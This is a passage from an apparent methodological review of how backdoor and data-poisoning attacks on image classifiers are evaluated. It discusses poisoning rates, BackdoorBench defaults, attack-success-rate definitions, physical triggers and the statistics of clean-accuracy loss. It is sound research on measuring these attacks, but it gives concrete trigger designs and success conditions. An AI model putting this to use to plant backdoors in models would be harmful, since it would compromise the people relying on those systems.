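Papers should therefore report the number of altered images and the size of the training set along with the percentage. For clean-label attacks, they should also report the share of the target class that was altered. Schwarzschild and colleagues also looked at how many images one attacker might plausibly supply to a training set collected from the web. In the first 100 Google image results for each CIFAR-10 class name, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 images.

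The percentage is even harder to interpret when the attacker controls training. WaNet, Bpp and DFST add triggers during training to part of each batch (the small group of images that the network processes at one time). A rate of 0.3% with batches of 100 means 0.3 triggered images per batch. Tajalli and colleagues therefore placed one triggered image in only some of the batches, so that the average matched the intended rate. Training software normally reshuffles the images after each pass, so over a whole training run the trigger can appear on many more different images than the rate suggests. In data poisoning, the same 0.3% refers to a fixed set of images.

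### The BackdoorBench protocol

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench so that researchers could compare attacks under the same conditions. Their supplement lists these default settings:

- Target class: class 0, for every attack
- Optimiser: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights, with momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 and batches of 128
- Length of training: 100 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 50 on GTSRB and 200 on Tiny ImageNet
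- BadNets trigger: a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner
- Blended trigger: a Hello Kitty picture mixed in at 20% strength
- Random seed: 0

BackdoorBench tests five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%. Its website offers the code and trained models, so other groups can repeat the experiments or start from the same backdoored networks. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), for example, uses the default attack settings at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, as part of 288 attack scenarios.

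In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues used the settings recommended in each attack's original paper. Where the paper recommended none, they looked for settings that reproduced its published results and kept those elsewhere. They did not tune each attack separately for every dataset and network, arguing that sensitivity to settings is part of a method's performance. That is reasonable, but a low score in BackdoorBench could come from settings that don't suit the dataset.

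The BackdoorBench protocol is unclear about augmentation, which had such a large effect on CLBD and HTBD. In the 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues state that they used basic training without extras such as augmentation, but in the extended version they suggest that augmentation slows the learning of BadNets because the patch is so small. The accuracy figures suggest that they did use augmentation. Their clean PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% on CIFAR-10 in the 2022 paper, while Schwarzschild and colleagues got 87.1% without augmentation and 95.0% with it on the closely related ResNet-18.

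Using class 0 as the only target seems to make little difference to the results for common attacks. Tajalli and colleagues retrained BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Bpp on CIFAR-10 with classes 1 and 2 as targets, and both clean accuracy and ASR changed by less than one point. However, they used a 5% poisoning rate, and the choice of target could matter more when the attack is close to failing.

### More poison, and which images to poison

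The BackdoorBench supplement gives the following success rates for two dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

| Poisoning rate | Altered images | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.1% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.7% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 88.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The two attacks are five points apart at a 10% poisoning rate, but at 0.1% Blended still works more than half the time, while BadNets has essentially failed. A paper that tests only one rate can make the gap between two attacks look large or small, so results at several rates are much more informative. A higher rate can also make the backdoor easier to remove, which a later section covers.

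The results in the BadNets column differ sharply from those in other work. Tajalli and colleagues took their BadNets code from BackdoorBench and measured 100% attack success at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and the opening example from Qi and colleagues reached 100% at 0.6%. For Blended, Tajalli and colleagues got 94.8% at 0.3%, which is close to the BackdoorBench result. They trained for 200 passes instead of 100, with a different learning-rate schedule and a slightly different network. Any of these might explain the BadNets gap, and nobody seems to have tested them separately. A small patch may depend more on the training recipe than a pattern covering the whole picture does.

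The choice of images can matter too. Most researchers pick them at random. Wu and colleagues compared this with three other strategies, all of which use a clean model to find pictures that it is unsure about:

- Least confidence: pictures whose correct class gets the lowest probability
- Maximum entropy: pictures for which the model spreads its probability most evenly over the classes
- Minimum margin: pictures for which the two most likely classes are closest together

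Wu and colleagues tried each strategy with four attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At a 10% poisoning rate, the strategies mostly gave similar results. At 1%, random choice and minimum margin generally did better than the other two. No strategy reliably beat random choice, and they describe finding one that does as an open problem. At low rates, a single random selection may make an attack look stronger or weaker than it usually is, so a researcher should draw a new set of images for each repeat run, or at least publish the list of altered images.

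### The same attacks on three networks

Tajalli and colleagues compared their two convolutional networks with the ViT-Small transformer on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. The first row gives each network's accuracy without poison, and the other rows give attack success rates.

| | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without poison | 94.7% | 93.5% | 80.62% |
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
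| Blend | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.12% |
| Bpp | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.47% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 28.7% | 23.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| DFBA | 100% | 100% | – |

WaNet and Bpp look almost perfect on ResNet18 but fail on ViT-Small. Bpp's 3.47% success rate there is close to the rate of ordinary mistakes, since a network that misclassifies about 20% of pictures assigns roughly 2% of all pictures to any one wrong class.

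BadNets, Blend and Narcissus work about as well on ViT-Small as on ResNet18, and Grond and Adap-Blend work better, so the results don't show that transformers resist backdoors in general. The ViT-Small was trained from scratch and reached a clean accuracy of only 80.62%. A network that classifies clean images poorly may also fail to learn triggers as faint as those of WaNet and Bpp.

In practice, people usually fine-tune a transformer pre-trained on a larger dataset. Wu and colleagues did this with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. The clean version was about 16 points more accurate than the clean ViT-Small, and all six attacks they tested had success rates between 92.6% and 99.8%. They added the triggers before enlarging the images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, so a 3 × 3 patch became about 21 × 21. The six attacks didn't include WaNet or Bpp, so the experiment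 can't show whether pre-training would make those two succeed. Testing that would require running both on the same transformer with and without pre-training.

Differences between convolutional networks are also hard to predict. Wu and colleagues found that WaNet, Bpp and SSBA (which computes a separate faint trigger for each picture) generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on two networks with residual connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. They suggest that these connections may amplify the backdoor. Bpp's results on VGG16, which has no such connections, fit this idea, but WaNet still reached an attack success rate of 99.4% there. The backdoored network's clean accuracy was, however, 4.6 points below the clean network's.

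### Repeating the training

Two networks trained with the same code and settings can differ because their initial weights and the order of their training images are random. Fixing the random seed, as in BackdoorBench, lets others reproduce a result exactly, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary with other seeds.

Suppose that five training runs of an attack on CIFAR-10 give success rates of 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 70%. (These numbers are invented.) The mean is 92%. To get the standard deviation:

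1. Subtract the mean from each result: 7, 6, 5, 4 and −22.
2. Square the differences and add them: 49 + 36 + 25 + 16 + 484 = 610.
3. Divide by the number of runs minus one: 610 / 4 = 152.5.
4. Take the square root: about 12.3 points.

The standard deviation measures how much results vary between training runs, which is separate from sampling error on the test set. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so for a single network with a 92% success rate the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 9,000), or about 0.3 points. A researcher who trains one network and reports "92% ± 0.3" has measured that network precisely, but the next one might score 70%. Testing on more images would reduce the standard error but not the 12.3-point standard deviation between runs.

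The mean of the five runs is also uncertain, with a standard error of 12.3 / √5, or 5.5 points. A mean of 92% poorly describes four runs above 95% and one at 70%. With so few runs, listing them all is easiest.

Each of the 100 trials by Schwarzschild and colleagues uses a new training run and a single test image, so the results combine variation between networks with variation between images. Their 86% success rate for CLBD could mean that the patch works on about 86% of images in every network, or that it works on every image in 86 networks and on none in the other 14. Testing many images on each of several networks would distinguish the two.

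Repeat runs matter more for some attacks than for others. In a five-seed test by Tajalli and colleagues, WaNet was the unstable attack, while one run is probably enough for BadNets, Blend and Bpp at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. The same group trained Adap-Patch and Grond 15 times each, and attack success reached at least 80% in 13 of the Adap-Patch runs and all of the Grond runs. Wu and colleagues repeated their poisoning-rate experiments, which included WaNet, with five seeds and describe the variation as small in most cases. WaNet's instability may therefore depend on the training recipe.

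The main obstacle to running enough trials is computing time. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studied classifiers that learn from captioned images, trained 32 models for each configuration because each model could hold only one backdoor. Testing three poisoning rates took about 10,000 GPU hours. At a rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded half the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 25 trials instead of 100 when training from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, so that groups with modest computing resources could use their benchmark. With 25 trials, the standard error can be as large as 10 percentage points.

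## Measuring the attack success rate

After training a backdoored network, the researcher applies the trigger to test images and counts how many the network assigns to the target class. Papers differ in which images they include in this count. The attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a network with no backdoor would assign the same images to the target class.

### Leaving out the target class

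Let *t* be the target class, *x* a test image with true label *y*, *T*(*x*) the same image with the trigger, and *f* the network's answer. For an attack with one target class:

ASR = (number of images with *y* ≠ *t* and *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*) / (number of images with *y* ≠ *t*)

On CIFAR-10, with airplane as the target, the steps are:

1. Take the 10,000 test images.
2. Remove the 1,000 airplanes.
3. Apply the trigger to the other 9,000 images.
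4. Count how many of them the network classifies as airplanes.
5. Divide by 9,000.

In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the same definition as a probability, the chance that a triggered image gets the target label given that its true label is different.

The attack success rate should exclude images of airplanes, the target class, because a network that classifies an airplane as an airplane is correct with or without a trigger. If the attack works on 5,400 of the 9,000 other images (60%) and 980 of the 1,000 airplanes are still classified as airplanes, including the airplanes raises the measured rate to 6,380 out of 10,000, or 63.8%.

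The error is larger for weaker attacks. A clean network correctly puts roughly 1,000 of the 10,000 images in the airplane class, so it would appear to have an ASR of about 10%. With *K* classes of equal size, a true rate of *s*, and a share *r* of target-class images still classified as the target, the inflated rate is *s* + (*r* − *s*)/*K*. The error almost disappears when *K* is large. The table uses the 60% and 98% from the example.

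| Dataset | Classes | Test images outside the target class | ASR with the target class left in | Apparent ASR of a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9,000 | 63.8% | About 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 9,900 | 60.4% | About 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 9,950 | 60.2% | About 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 49,950 | 60.04% | About 0.1% |

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, seem to have included the target class when measuring attack success. They trained face-recognition networks on photographs of ten people and used each person in turn as the target. Their networks without a backdoor were 99% to 100% accurate, yet had an average attack success rate of 10%. Networks this accurate should score close to zero on photographs of the other nine people alone. If they did count the target person's photographs,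 the lowest success rate in their main results, 58%, corresponds to about 53% without those photographs.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy uses the same 9,000 triggered images but counts those that still get their true label:

Robust accuracy = (number of images with *y* ≠ *t* and *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*) / (number of images with *y* ≠ *t*)

ASR and robust accuracy are guaranteed to add up to at most 100% only if images from the target class are excluded, because a triggered airplane classified as an airplane would count towards both. Suppose that 35% of the 9,000 images in the example are still classified correctly. Without the airplanes, ASR is 60% and robust accuracy is 35%, and the remaining 5% of images are assigned to other classes. Including the airplanes raises the two figures to 63.8% and 41.3%, which add up to 105.1%.

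Wu and colleagues use the gap between this sum and 100% to judge how well defences restore the right answer. The gap was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and they attribute this order to the growing number of classes. Clean accuracy probably explains part of the order, but not all of it, since it is higher on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. Their PreAct-ResNet18 classifies only 57.81% of clean Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly, so its robust accuracy can hardly exceed 58% even if the trigger has no effect. Clean accuracy is therefore a better reference point for robust accuracy than 100%.

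### Definitions in use

Some papers define ASR more loosely. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines it as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the target label, and doesn't mention excluding images that already belong to the target class. The code behind such a definition may still exclude those images, but a reader can't tell from the wording.

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes the success rate as the share of triggered inputs classified as the target label, but its formula divides misclassifications by all cases. Taken literally, the formula counts any wrong answer as a success. One of the paper's face-recognition networks had a clean accuracy of 74.2%, so it would score about 26% by this formula without a trigger.

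Other differences come from the attacks themselves, since not every attack has a single target class.

| Type of attack | Images to count | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Any class to one target | All test images outside the target class | The target class |
| One source class to one target | Test images of the source class | The target class |
| All-to-all | All test images | The class paired with the image's true class, often the next in the numbering |
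| Any class to any target | For each target, all test images outside it | The target chosen for that image |

In an all-to-all attack, no class has to be removed from the test set, because every image has a target that differs from its true label. The network generally has to recognise a cat before it can output the label paired with "cat", so the attack success rate (ASR) tends not to rise much above clean accuracy. An ASR of 90% may be close to the maximum for an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, but it would be unremarkable for an attack with one target.

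*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks in which the attacker can choose any target class. It computes the ASR for each target on images from the other classes and reports the average. With ten classes, an average of 90% could mean 90% for every target, or 100% for nine targets and 0% for the tenth, so the lowest ASR is worth reporting too.

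### Source-specific attacks

A source-specific attack should work only on images from classes the attacker has picked. For example, a trigger might turn airplanes into horses but leave dogs alone. To train a model to behave this way, the attacker also adds the trigger to some dog images but keeps their correct labels. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) call these images cover samples in *CASSOCK*.

Measuring such an attack requires both the ASR on the source classes and the false-activation rate, which is the share of triggered images from other classes that the network also assigns to the target. Wang and colleagues call the latter the false positive rate, but it is unrelated to a detector's false alarms.

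One experiment compared a standard source-specific attack with a version that makes the trigger more transparent on the poisoned images than on the cover samples. Each attack had one source class, and the results are averages over six runs.

| Dataset | Standard: ASR | Standard: false activation | CASSOCK, transparent trigger: ASR | CASSOCK, transparent trigger: false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
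| MNIST | 97.18% | 5.6% | 99.12% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.84% | 13.7% | 95.28% | 1.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.44% | 15.1% | 95.92% | 2.3% |

The usual ASR over all classes except the target would be misleading here, because it would make both attacks look like failures and rank CASSOCK, the better attack, below the standard one. On CIFAR-10 it would average one source class with eight others, which gives (92.84 + 8 × 13.7) / 9, or 22.5%, for the standard attack and 11.9% for CASSOCK.

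The ASR on the source class alone doesn't show that an attack is source-specific. If the source class is airplane, an ordinary attack that makes the model label every triggered image a horse also scores close to 100%.

Some papers test one source class without claiming that the trigger has no effect on other classes. For instance, *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors that make a model classify images of one class as another. Its success rates are not directly comparable with a rate over all nine non-target classes of CIFAR-10.

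### Cross-trigger tests

Some attacks compute a different trigger for every image. If the trigger for one image also works on all the others, the attack effectively uses a universal trigger, and a defender could search for one. The usual ASR test doesn't detect this because it applies to each image only the trigger computed for that image.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) adds a cross-trigger test, which applies to each test image a trigger computed for another image chosen at random. The cross-trigger accuracy is the share of these images that the model still labels correctly.

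| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

Nguyen and Tran conclude that a trigger made for one image doesn't work on others. That is mostly right, but on CIFAR-10 a trigger taken from another image lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. The extra errors could be images that the model classified as the target class, or images that the pattern merely made harder to recognise. Reporting the share classified as the target class would distinguish the two.

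Training also prepared the network for this test. About 10% of the training images carried their own trigger and the target label, and another 10% carried another image's trigger and the correct label. An attack trained without the second group might do much worse.

### The score of a clean network

Even when images of the target class are excluded, a clean network has an attack success rate above zero because it misclassifies some other images as the target. This rate depends on how similar the classes look.

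Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this baseline for attacks with one source class on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-32 on clean labels, applied the trigger to the 1,000 test images of the source class, and counted how many the model classified as the target class. The rate was 0.1% for truck to deer and 6.1% for dog to cat.

The baseline rate of ordinary mistakes hardly matters when an attack succeeds 95% of the time, but it matters a lot for weak attacks and for ASR after a defence. An ASR of 6% means the backdoor is probably gone if the attack is meant to make the model label dogs as cats, but it is sixty times the baseline if the attack is meant to make the model label trucks as deer.

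Using a single source class can raise the baseline considerably. The 61 dogs would add only 0.7 percentage points to an ASR measured over all 9,000 images outside the cat class. A fair baseline therefore needs the same test images, trigger and kind of network as the attack, with the network trained without the poison.

### Triggers that fool clean networks

Most triggers don't affect a clean network's predictions. A small patch in the corner of an image, for example, doesn't make the network classify a dog as a cat. But an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern calculated to push an image towards a wrong class, can work on networks that have no backdoor.

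Huang and colleagues use such perturbations as triggers. They train a clean network and use it to calculate a perturbation for each image and target, changing each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They add these perturbations to some training images, and calculate new ones the same way when attacking the finished model.

They report that such perturbations have a low success rate without poisoned data and a much higher one with it. The size of this gap matters because only the increase over a clean model is evidence of a backdoor. With an ASR of 80%, the attacker usually gets the desired answer, but the evidence of a backdoor is much weaker if the same trigger gets 70% on a clean model than if it gets 1%.

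Even when a model is known to have a backdoor, a high success rate doesn't prove that an attack used it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* uses a standard method to compute adversarial perturbations for backdoored models, aiming at the backdoor's target class. The perturbations often succeed, but they may exploit an unrelated weakness instead of the backdoor.

Testing the same perturbation on a clean network helps, but its failure on that network is not conclusive. A perturbation fitted to one network may fail on another simply because the weights differ. A stricter control would also include a new perturbation calculated for the clean network. If that works just as often, the original result gives little information about the backdoor.

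### Sampling error

An ASR of 95% on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 images outside the target class has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, by the formula in the previous section. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 94.5% to 95.5%. Two separately measured attacks at 95.0% and 95.3% are therefore indistinguishable, even before considering variation between training runs.

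The interval grows quickly when only one source class counts:

| Test images | Example | 95% interval around an ASR of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | CIFAR-10, all classes except the target | ± 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | CIFAR-10, one source class | ± 1.4 points |
| 100 | CIFAR-100, one source class | ± 4.3 points |
| 50 | Tiny ImageNet, one source class | ± 6.0 points |

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 9,000 attempts succeed, it gives an error of zero, although a true rate of 99.97% would be plausible. The 0.1% baseline for truck to deer is based on one picture in 1,000, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6%.

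### Stronger triggers at test time

An attacker may want a faint trigger in the training images, which someone might inspect, and a stronger one at test time. The reported ASR is then measured with the stronger trigger, while any claim about how little the training images changed describes only the faint one.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard pattern as its trigger. It limits how much the trigger may change the training images, and sets the trigger's strength separately for activating the backdoor at test time. The paper reports an ASR of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 after altering 20 training images, with each colour value changed by at most 10 out of 255. A reader also needs the activation strength to know what the test images looked like.

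CASSOCK also uses a transparent trigger on the poisoned training images and an opaque one at test time. In the attacks Souri and colleagues studied, the patch never appears in the training images. FLIP, the attack Dey and Islam investigated, changes only the labels, so no patch appears in its training images either.

A stronger trigger usually raises the ASR, so a comparison between two attacks is unfair if only one of them uses a stronger trigger. Ideally, a paper would report the ASR at several trigger strengths, including the one used in training. The clean network needs testing at each strength too, since a strong trigger can cause mistakes even without a backdoor.

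Small changes to the test trigger can matter just as much. FLIP's published success rate is 99.9% with a patch in all four corners. Dey and Islam got 32.4% with a patch in one corner, even though clean accuracy was almost identical (89.94%, compared with 89.91%). They warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison.

### Digital and photographed triggers

Most of these tests add the trigger with software, so its pixels are exactly as intended in every test image. Photographing a physical trigger adds blur, noise and compression, and the trigger may be at an angle or in poor light.

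In their 2025 paper on attacks that change only labels, Xu and colleagues processed CIFAR-10 images in several ways after adding the trigger. SIG adds a faint wave pattern, and LF uses a smooth, low-frequency one. The last row gives the range of clean accuracies across the four backdoored networks.

| Attack | ASR, no change | JPEG compression | Smoothing | Colour shift | Affine transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
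| BadNets | 73.8% | 50.8% | 3.3% | 53.1% | 49.8% |
| Blend | 94.1% | 66.3% | 2.6% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| SIG | 80.4% | 89.8% | 70.1% | 74.3% | 60.0% |
| LF | 86.1% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 89.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 93–94% | 79–80% | 40–44% | 82–87% | 80–86% |

Smoothing nearly eliminates the BadNets and Blend backdoors but leaves LF intact, presumably because smoothing removes fine detail and LF's pattern has little of it. The 88.0% for LF may overstate the backdoor's effect, because the network misclassifies about 60% of smoothed images even without a trigger, and some of those may fall in the target class. The right baseline would be a clean network tested on smoothed images.

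Wenger and colleagues tested real objects as triggers, taking 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 2,670 of them with one of seven triggers. The earlier evidence they cite is limited to one example of a stop sign with a yellow sticky note and a study of glasses that had mixed results on a small set of images. The table gives their success rates when a quarter of the training images were poisoned.

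| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo (outline or filled in) | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Earrings were the weakest trigger on two of the three networks. Their 85% attack success rate on DenseNet isn't strong evidence that the trigger worked either, because clean accuracy there was only 63%. The network may have been assigning many people to the target whether or not they wore earrings.

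The earrings' position seems to be the problem. Wenger and colleagues used image editing to move triggers around and retrained VGG16 each time. Earrings had a success rate of 99% when placed on the face, while the rates for sunglasses and bandanas fell to 81% and 72% when they were moved off it. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, so a trigger at the edge has less influence.

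These tests are small. The 2,670 photographs cover seven triggers, with about 380 for each, and some of those were used for training. The remaining photographs show the same ten people, so they are less independent than the same number of CIFAR-10 images. The attacks also poison a quarter of the training set, far more than most digital attacks need.

In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues poisoned the training set with digitally inserted sunglasses and bandanas, then tested the networks on people wearing the real objects. The success rates with real objects closely followed those with digital triggers. This suggests that a digital test can predict physical success when the trigger imitates a large object on the face. The result is much weaker evidence that digital tests predict physical success for a 3 × 3 pixel patch or a faint pattern across the whole picture, which a camera might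 not capture.

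## Measuring clean accuracy and its trade-off with attack success

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. Unlike the attack success rate, it includes images of the target class, so on CIFAR-10 it is computed over all 10,000 test images.

A backdoor's effect on normal performance is measured as the drop in clean accuracy compared with a clean model trained in the same way. In a 2023 study of trigger size, position and colour, Abad and colleagues trained five clean models for each of twelve combinations of dataset and network. They subtracted the backdoored models' average accuracy from the average accuracy of those five.

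### The matched clean model

A matched clean model has the same network, training recipe and number of passes through the data as the backdoored one. An accuracy figure copied from another paper rarely meets these conditions. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), the same CIFAR-10 recipe gave 92.89% accuracy after 100 passes and 94.22% after 200. A backdoored network trained for 200 passes could lose one percentage point of accuracy because of the backdoor and still score above the 100-pass figure.

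Even a clean model from the same paper may not be a matched baseline. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports 95.59% accuracy for a clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When 25 correctly labelled bird pictures in the training set carried a BadNets patch, accuracy was 94.28%, averaged over three repeats, and ASR was only 2.6%. The 1.3-point drop seems more likely to come from some other difference in training than from 25 correctly labelled pictures in 50,000.

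The next table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the ResNet18 networks trained by Tajalli and colleagues. Each cell lists the result for the higher poisoning rate first, then the lower one. The poisoning rates are the same as in the earlier table of success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (clean: 94.7%) | CIFAR-100 (73.3%) | Tiny ImageNet (59.2%) | Imagenette (87.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
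| BadNets | −0.2 / 0.0 | −0.4 / +0.2 | −0.8 / −0.1 | +0.6 / +0.4 |
| Blend | −0.4 / +0.1 | −0.9 / +0.3 | −1.0 / −0.5 | +0.9 / +0.9 |
| WaNet | −1.3 / −1.2 | −6.5 / −6.7 | −1.3 / −0.6 | −1.1 / −8.6 |
| Bpp | −0.3 / −0.1 | −0.3 / −0.3 | +0.2 / −0.7 | +1.2 / +0.6 |
| Adap-Patch | −0.8 / −0.2 | −2.4 / −0.6 | −2.2 / −0.8 | −0.1 / +0.4 |
| Adap-Blend | −0.7 / −0.1 | −1.5 / −0.7 | −1.6 / −0.3 | −0.1 / +0.8 |
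| DFST | +0.3 / +0.1 | +0.3 / +0.3 | 0.0 / −0.4 | +1.0 / +0.7 |
| Narcissus | −0.3 / 0.0 | −0.3 / −0.5 | −0.2 / −0.2 | +0.1 / +1.0 |
| Grond | 0.0 / −0.2 | +1.4 / +1.4 | −0.2 / −0.5 | −0.7 / −0.3 |
| DFBA | −0.4 | −1.3 | −3.3 | −0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, every attack except WaNet lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. With WaNet, clean accuracy falls from 73.3% to 66.8% on CIFAR-100 at the higher rate. On Imagenette, it falls from 87.7% to 79.1% at the lower rate, where the attack succeeds only 61% of the time.

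On Imagenette, 12 of the 19 backdoored networks were more accurate than the clean one. Backdoors are unlikely to improve a classifier, so the single clean network probably came from an unlucky training run. Grond's gain of 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 may instead come from its training code, because Tajalli and colleagues trained Grond with its inventors' code and the clean networks with BackdoorBench code. If the inventors' code generally produces slightly more accurate networks, the gain could hide a loss of accuracy caused by the backdoor.

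DFBA edits the weights of a trained network, so the natural comparison is with the same network before the edit. Any difference between the two is due to the edit, not to variation from retraining.

### Is a drop of 0.4 points real?

At the higher poisoning rate, Blend lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.7% to 94.3%, which is 40 more mistakes on 10,000 images. The formula used for success rates gives standard errors of 0.22 points for the clean network and 0.23 for the backdoored one. Their 95% intervals, 94.3% to 95.1% and 93.8% to 94.8%, overlap.

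If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.22² + 0.23²), or 0.32 points. The drop is 1.24 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

But both networks classify the same images, and most of those are easy for both or hard for both. McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the images that exactly one network gets right. Let *b* be the number that only the clean network gets right, and *c* the number that only the backdoored network gets right:

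*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Here *b* − *c* is 40. Computing *b* + *c* requires each network's answer for every image, but a large experiment on clean networks gives a plausible value. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points.

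Jordan also found that a network's mistakes on different images are nearly independent of each other. This makes it possible to work out how often two runs disagree:

1. Suppose that a share *ε* of the runs misclassify a given image. Two runs then differ on it with probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*).
2. If mistakes are independent, the variance of accuracy over *n* images is the sum of *ε*(1 − *ε*) over all images, divided by *n*².
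3. The expected number of images on which two runs differ is therefore 2*n*² times the variance.
4. Independent mistakes would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, so the number is 2 × 10,000² × 0.00145², or about 420.

With 420 such images, *b* is 230 and *c* is 190, so *z* is 40/√420, or 1.95. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The drop looked unremarkable with separate error bars but is borderline in this test. If there were 800 such images and the gap were still 40, *z* would fall to 1.4.

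Several training runs are still necessary, because the paired test compares only two particular networks. Jordan's best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points with no backdoor in either. With five clean and five backdoored networks, and a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be 0.15 × √(2/5), or 0.09 points, so a drop of 0.4 points would be clear.

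Repeat runs also matter when training is unstable. After only four passes through the data, Jordan's networks varied by 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected if their mistakes were independent, so some networks really were worse than others. A paired test could therefore correctly find that an unstable backdoored network is worse than its clean counterpart, even though the attack didn't cause the difference. WaNet may well have this problem, because its success rate varies so much between seeds.

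A researcher who trains many backdoored networks and reports only the best can hide a drop in accuracy without having a better network. Jordan estimates that the accuracy of fully trained networks on new images varies by only 0.033 points. The quarter of runs that did best on half of the test images were just 0.02 points above average on the other half. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) confirms the pattern with 10,000 runs per setting of a much faster training recipe. When training is that fast, computing time is no longer much of a reason not to repeat runs on CIFAR-10.

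*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) is an early example of better reporting. For one group of 25 backdoored classifiers, it reports a clean accuracy of 91.3% (standard deviation 0.3 points) and an ASR of 97.8% (standard deviation 3.5 points).

### Where the trade-off comes from

An attacker can often raise the ASR by poisoning more images, but this leaves the network fewer clean images to learn from. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, the clean accuracy of a large ResNet on Tiny ImageNet fell from 83.96% without poison to 82.90% with 0.5% of the training set poisoned and 81.90% with 2%. On CIFAR-10, the same network lost only 0.3 percentage points with 2% poisoned.

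The loss of clean accuracy can stay small even at very high poisoning rates. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested simpler classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The largest loss was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with 20% of the training set poisoned, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses the effect of trigger strength on simple linear classifiers mathematically and checks the predictions on CIFAR-10. At a fixed poisoning rate, a stronger trigger in the training images raises clean accuracy, because strongly marked images are easy to classify and so interfere less with learning the ordinary ones. As the training trigger gets stronger, the classifier's sensitivity to the trigger, which determines the ASR for a fixed test trigger, first rises and then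 falls. Strengthening the training trigger therefore improves both measures up to that peak and trades ASR for clean accuracy beyond it. It is less certain whether deep networks follow the same curve.

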